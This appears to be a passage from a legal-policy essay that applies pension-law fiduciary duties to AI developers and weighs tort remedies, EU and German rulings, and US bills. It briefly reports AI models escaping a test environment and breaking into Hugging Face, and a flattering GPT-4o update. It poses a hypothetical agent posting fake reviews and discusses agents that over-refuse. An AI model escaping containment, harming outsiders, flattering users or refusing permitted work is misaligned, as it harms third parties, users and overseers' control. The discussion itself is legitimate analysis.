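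**Advertising.** OpenAI introduced advertisements on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in early 2026, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026). A labeled advertisement beside an answer is compatible with loyalty if the payment has no effect on the answer. But advertising also gives a company a financial incentive to keep people in conversation, the conflict of interest that most concerns Lange. For Lange, relying on satisfaction ratings is at first only a question of competence, but it becomes disloyal if the company knows that the ratings are misleading and does nothing because a correction would reduce engagement. By that test, the April 2025 update looks careless rather than disloyal, since OpenAI reversed it within days.

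The simplest rule would ban referral fees. A milder one could follow the part of section 408(g) that bars an adviser's fees from varying with the investments people choose. Charging every shop the same percentage would not be enough. At 5 percent, the company would earn $17.50 on a $350 phonograph but $15 if its agent found the same one for $300. A fixed fee of $10 per purchase would remove the incentive to choose the higher price, though the company would still earn nothing when its agent advised someone not to buy.

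**Self-preference.** Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Markets Act already forbids certain large platforms from favoring their own products. A similar ban for agents would be easier to enforce than the "materially undermine" test they propose, but it would need an exception for users who ask for the company's product by name.

Genasci Smith and colleagues compare a company that exploits its users' data to a lawyer who trades stocks on a client's confidential information. The lawyer is in breach even if the client loses nothing, so their proposed consent rule covers model training. Read literally, the rule would also restrict a developer that searched its logs for signs of harm, which a duty to monitor requires. A statute should allow this monitoring without separate consent but forbid the company to reuse the results for advertising. Even then, as Lange acknowledges,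 monitoring for harm gives a company more power over its users.

### Losses that nobody notices

When a pension committee breaches its duty, the loss is usually money missing from identified accounts. A disloyal AI agent's users may each lose only a few dollars without noticing.

Disgorgement, which makes a wrongdoer give up its profits, suits this problem well. ERISA already requires it of fiduciaries who profit from a plan's assets. Suppose an agent steers 200,000 bookings to partner hotels, and on each one the user loses $6 and the company earns $15. Users lose $1.2 million in total, and the company collects $3 million. If the company only had to compensate users, it would keep $1.8 million. Disgorgement would take the full $3 million, and a court could order it without working out what each user had lost.

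It does much less about carelessness, because a company earns nothing when its agent deletes someone's emails. A fixed payment of $500 per affected user would make claims worth bringing, but one faulty update that affected a million people would cost $500 million, however minor the damage. Penalties that a regulator could adjust to the seriousness of the breach seem better.

Psychological harm fits neither remedy. People involved told the Journal that OpenAI credited GPT-4o with contributing to big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users. But nobody could say how much of the resulting revenue came from flattery, and returning it would not compensate a bereaved family. Such cases belong mainly in ordinary injury law, though records required by a duty of prudence could help families prove them.

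Because private lawsuits would miss so much, a public enforcer would need the power to demand logs and test agents itself. The incident reports that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose would cover unauthorized actions, financial damage, and major, harmful departures from instructions, with deadlines that depend on severity. But a company that searches carefully will find more to report than one that doesn't. If the FTC treated a long list of incidents as proof of carelessness, companies would have a reason to stop looking, so it should be toughest on companies that failed to look for incidents.

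The duty would not protect users if companies could remove it in their terms of service. A statute would need to ban such waivers, as section 410 of ERISA does. It should also say whether the terms can bar class actions, an issue that still divides the courts in pension cases. Users could still take risks of their own, but the developer would have to test its agent even if a programmer turned off the agent's permission checks.

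### What the duty would cost

Users would probably have fewer options. A developer that might be liable for an old model's faults has a reason to retire it early. Under such a duty, users who preferred GPT-4o might have lost it permanently in August 2025. Developers might also copy one another's safest designs, as employers say pension committees already do with their investment menus.

Agents might also refuse more requests. An agent that does nothing never overspends, so a developer could pass many tests of caution with a useless product. Greenwood's framework counts unjustified refusals as failures, and any legal standard would have to do the same. Otherwise developers would be liable only when their agents did too much, and users would bear the losses from agents that did too little.

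Fixed costs would burden small deployers most. An audit that costs $200,000 a year comes to 20 cents per user for a deployer with a million users, but $200 per user for one with a thousand. Exempting small firms would be a mistake, because the worst fees in 401(k) plans were in small plans. A better rule would let a small deployer rely in good faith on the developer's tests of the underlying model, as a plan administrator may rely on a fund company's figures. The deployer would then test only what it had added, such as its own instructions and connections to shops.

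A duty to monitor is hardest to apply to open-weight models. OpenAI could replace the faulty GPT-4o update within about a day because it controlled the systems that ran ChatGPT. A developer that has published a model's weights can warn people, stop distributing the model and release a corrected version, but it cannot recall the copies. Its duty of prudence would therefore apply mainly before release, and anyone who later offered the model to the public would have to monitor it. A duty to recall bad models would amount to a ban on publishing weights, and that ban would protect some users at the expense of others. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the people who protested the model's removal could have kept using it, even if it was harming some of them.

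## What if the user's instruction harms someone else?

A worker who picks a bad fund loses mainly their own savings, although a spouse or heirs may lose too. But a user's instruction to an AI agent can hurt someone who never used the agent. That person would have no claim for breach of fiduciary duty, because the developer would owe the duty only to the user. The pension comparison is weakest here, and liability for such harm would have to come mostly from other areas of law.

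Suppose a café owner tells an AI agent to bring in more customers, and the agent posts forty fake one-star reviews of the café across the street. The rival loses $12,000 in sales. The test under Section 404(c) would be whether the loss resulted from the owner's choice, but the rival made no choice and never agreed to bear the results of someone else's choice.

### Would a more loyal agent do more harm?

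A duty as strict as ERISA's might require an agent to harm other people, because the agent would have to act solely in the user's interest. It would have a reason to reserve tables at ten restaurants for Saturday night and cancel nine at the last minute, so that the user could decide late. If each empty table costs a restaurant $120, the restaurants lose $1,080 in total. This is usually legal, though most human assistants would be embarrassed to do it. The Stanford proposal forbids only certain kinds of steering, so a developer could stop its agent from doing this without breaching the duty.

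Fiduciary law already limits what an agent owes a client. Loyalty does not require the agent to break the law, and a trustee who carelessly lets a trust's building collapse on a passer-by cannot use loyalty to the beneficiaries as a defense. A statute on AI should set the same limits, and should also let developers forbid conduct that is lawful but unfair to outsiders.

Such harm can also occur without loyalty to a user. The agents that acted against real people in AISI's cybersecurity exercise were pursuing a goal in a test and had no customer whose interests they could put first.

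### Instructions that a trustee must refuse

Under section 403(a)(1) of ERISA, a plan can have a "directed trustee", who holds the plan's assets but takes orders from another fiduciary, such as the employer's investment committee. The trustee must follow only proper directions, meaning those that comply with the plan's terms and do not violate ERISA. If the committee orders a bank to lend $2 million of the plan's money to the employer, the bank must normally refuse, because ERISA prohibits such loans.

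Under Labor Department guidance from 2004, a bank acting as a directed trustee may not follow an order that it knows or should know is improper, but it does not have to decide whether every order is wise. It will rarely need to question the prudence of buying publicly traded shares, for example.

The section 404(c) regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations lets a fiduciary decline a worker's instruction that would cause a prohibited transaction or create taxable income for the plan, and the plan can specify other grounds. The fiduciary may also decline an instruction that could lose more than the account holds, and has good reason to, because it would get no relief from liability for following it.

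That last rule is the closest pension law comes to protecting other people from a participant's choice. Suppose a worker with $50,000 wants to borrow 1,000 shares and sell them at $40 each, expecting the price to fall. If the price rises to $120, buying the shares back costs $80,000 more than the worker received. The account can cover only $50,000 of that, so the plan or the broker could lose the other $30,000.

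These rules give some support to a developer whose agent refuses to hack a bank or post fake reviews. They also suggest the developer should publish its grounds for refusal in advance, as a plan does. They give much less support for refusing an instruction just because it is foolish. Unless the plan provides otherwise, a fiduciary must carry out the 63-year-old's order to put everything into small-company stocks. Similarly, an agent should buy an overpriced ticket if the user still wants it after a warning, but it should refuse to write fake reviews however clearly the owner asks for them.

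Pension law is little help when an instruction is lawful but harms outsiders. A worker may invest in a company whose factory pollutes a river, and the regulation doesn't let the fiduciary refuse because of the pollution. The grounds for refusal protect the plan, its tax status and its members. A developer that wants to protect outsiders has to justify refusing on other grounds, mainly tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as careless injury and defamation.

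### What the rival café could claim

If the owner ordered the fake reviews, the rival can sue the owner for publishing damaging falsehoods. If the owner asked only for more customers, the owner may have done nothing wrong, and the rival will want to sue the developer.

The rival could argue that the developer was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. But because the rival's loss is purely financial, this claim would probably fail even if better testing would have revealed the problem. Someone physically injured by an agent's mistake would have a much better chance.

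Under product liability, the injured person must show that a product was defective, for example because of an unsafe design or a missing warning. US courts have begun to apply this law to AI. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a claim proceed against the developer of a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide. The victim was a user, but a pedestrian hit by a car with defective brakes can sue the carmaker, so in principle a person harmed by someone else's use of an AI could sue its developer.

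Like negligence, product liability generally does not cover purely financial losses, such as the rival café's. It may also fail to cover a model that nobody has sold. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists models used only inside a company among the doctrine's limits. This gap is serious because OpenAI's models were in a test environment when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face.

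Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If the café owner counts as the deployer, the rival would get its $12,000 from the owner, just as if a waiter had posted the reviews. This would be harsh on an owner who asked only for more customers.

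The doctrine also requires the employee to have committed a wrong, but software owes no legal duties, so a court would have to ask whether a person who did the same thing would be liable. That is easy to answer for fake reviews, but much harder for a strange error that no person would make.

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would keep negligence as the main rule and extend it in two ways. Outsiders could recover for economic or emotional injury when a model does something much like serious human wrongdoing. When a model does something that resembles an intentional wrong or a crime, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety, a jury could hear the case without further evidence of carelessness. The rival could take its claim to a jury without first finding out what went wrong in training. This seems sensible, because an outsider has even less access to the developer's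 records than a user does.

### Europe's new directive and a German ruling

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to software put on the market from December 9, 2026. Under it, injured people must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce, and it cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

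The directive covers physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. Only people can claim, not companies, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for work. Someone hurt by a medical agent's wrong dose would therefore have a strong new claim, but the rival café would have none.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left.

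National courts can fill some of these gaps. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results. An overview had falsely said that a publisher ran subscription scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that under German law, a search engine is normally liable for other people's pages only after someone has notified it of a clear violation. But the court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it contained claims that appeared in none of the pages it cited.

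The court also reasoned that treating overviews like search results would leave victims without a remedy, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The court ordered Google not to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order is interim and doesn't compensate anyone for the false statements.

Google argued that users could check the answer. The court rejected this defense because the overview read as a complete answer and had no visible warning that it might be unreliable. Google still maintains that "people can dig deeper and verify", as The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports.

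The defense faces a more basic objection when an outsider sues. A reader who does not check an answer may deserve to bear the loss from believing it, but here the loss falls on the publisher. A company that tells users to check output in its terms of service may shift a loss to them, but it should not be able to shift that loss to a publisher who never agreed to the terms. A prominent warning could still help if it made fewer readers believe the claim.

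Other German courts have reached similar results, including one in Hamburg that applied personality rights to a fabricated claim in a chatbot's output. The Federal Court of Justice may settle the question in an appeal from a court in Hamm. Vetrugno concludes that any company that uses a generative system to communicate with the public is now responsible for the system's output, but the Munich order is only interim and cannot support so broad a conclusion. The Munich case also concerned a summary that Google chose to publish, so it does not determine who is liable when a user tells an agent to write something defamatory.

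### Proposals in Congress

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new AI rules, but Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who pays when an agent causes damage. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it was unsettled whether users "share legal responsibility for what they instruct those models to do". Members of Congress have proposed several answers, but none is law.

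The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI nationwide. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), developers could be liable for defective design and for failing to warn. Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorized changes, but could ask a court to dismiss them if the developer was available and solvent. The bill's text, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, even for personal purposes. The café owner would therefore be a deployer, and ordering fake reviews would probably count as misuse. The bill defines a claimant as any person who brings a liability action, which is broad enough to include the rival.

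Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a narrower bill on hacking by AI agents (Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026)). Before introducing it, Hawley said it would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026)). This is closer to the pension model than the other proposals are, because it makes each side responsible for its own decisions. But recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers because of a fault its developer had carelessly overlooked, the hospital might recover nothing under the bill.

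The draft SAFE AI Act would give third parties more protection. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That seems to cover the break-in at Hugging Face, and perhaps the fake reviews if the owner asked only for more customers. If the owner ordered the reviews, liability would depend largely on whose intention counted, because the owner intended them but the developer did not. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are still seeking comments on the draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

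A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI safety, would go furthest, but it covers only catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control, so a developer could not escape liability by showing that a user gave the instruction. The bill would also void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability.

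| Rule | What an outsider must show | Covers physical injury? | Covers financial loss alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness caused the harm | Yes | Rarely |
| US product liability | A defect caused the harm | Yes | Usually not |
| Revised EU directive | A defect caused the harm | Yes | No |
| Vicarious liability | The agent did something that would be a wrong if a person did it | Yes | Sometimes |
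| SAFE AI Act draft | A model's unintended action caused the harm | Probably | Depends on the final text |
| Fiduciary duty to the user | No showing is enough | No | No |

### Would liability stop developers from looking for risks?

Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their models. An engineer's memo about a possible danger can become the best evidence against the company, while a company that never investigated can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. This is especially worrying because society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models might do.

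One reply is that developers will prevent more harm if they have to pay for it. Schneier makes this argument about Google's overviews, citing tests that found mistakes about 10 percent of the time. From that rate, Schneier calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second, which is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary. But a company that pays nothing for false statements about strangers has little financial reason to reduce them, whatever the true number. One such stranger, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, is suing Google in Ontario because an overview falsely identified him as a sex offender.

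*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) offers another reply. It uses case studies from fields such as aviation and nuclear energy to argue that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. That is plausible for a company whose records show that it found a danger and fixed it. The argument is less reassuring for a company that found a danger, could not fix it and released the model anyway, though such a company probably should face the risk of a lawsuit.

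Courts could also treat a failure to investigate as careless in itself, which would make ignorance a poor defense. Strict liability would weaken that defense further, since the developer would pay whether or not it knew about the danger. But the developer would still have a reason to hide evidence that its model caused the harm.

Strict liability can also deter developers from releasing useful models, which is part of Ramakrishnan's case for negligence. Suppose a model is worth $10 million to society, but its developer earns only $2 million from it, and the model does $3 million of harm despite reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $1 million by releasing the model and so might not release it, even though society would be $7 million better off with it. Under negligence, the developer would release it and the victims would bear the $3 million. That is hard to justify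 to the victims, and a public compensation fund might be better than either rule.

Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not enough, not that developers should be free from it. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, government bodies or independent experts would also check, before harm occurs, whether developers were investigating risks properly. The White House has taken a step toward such checks. In October, its AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately, and it has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

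### What a duty to the user could add

A fiduciary duty could still help outsiders indirectly. A developer that tests its agent to protect users may also find faults that would hurt other people. An agent that leaks its user's medical records, for example, may leak a stranger's too. But outsiders get less of this indirect protection when the user gains from the harm. The café owner is unlikely to complain about a rise in customers, so a developer that relied on users' complaints would probably not learn about the fake reviews.

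The duty would matter more after an outsider had won a claim against the user. Suppose the owner asked only for more customers, and a court held the owner vicariously liable and ordered the owner to pay the rival $12,000. That would then be the owner's own loss, and a fiduciary duty would let the owner recover it from the developer if the developer had carelessly released an agent prone to such conduct. By contrast, Anthropic's consumer terms would make the user pay Anthropic's costs if the rival sued Anthropic.

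An owner who ordered the fake reviews should not be able to pass the $12,000 on to the developer. Under the pension regulation's test, the loss would be the "direct and necessary result" of the owner's own instruction. The rival might still have a claim against the developer if a reasonably careful developer would have made its agent refuse.
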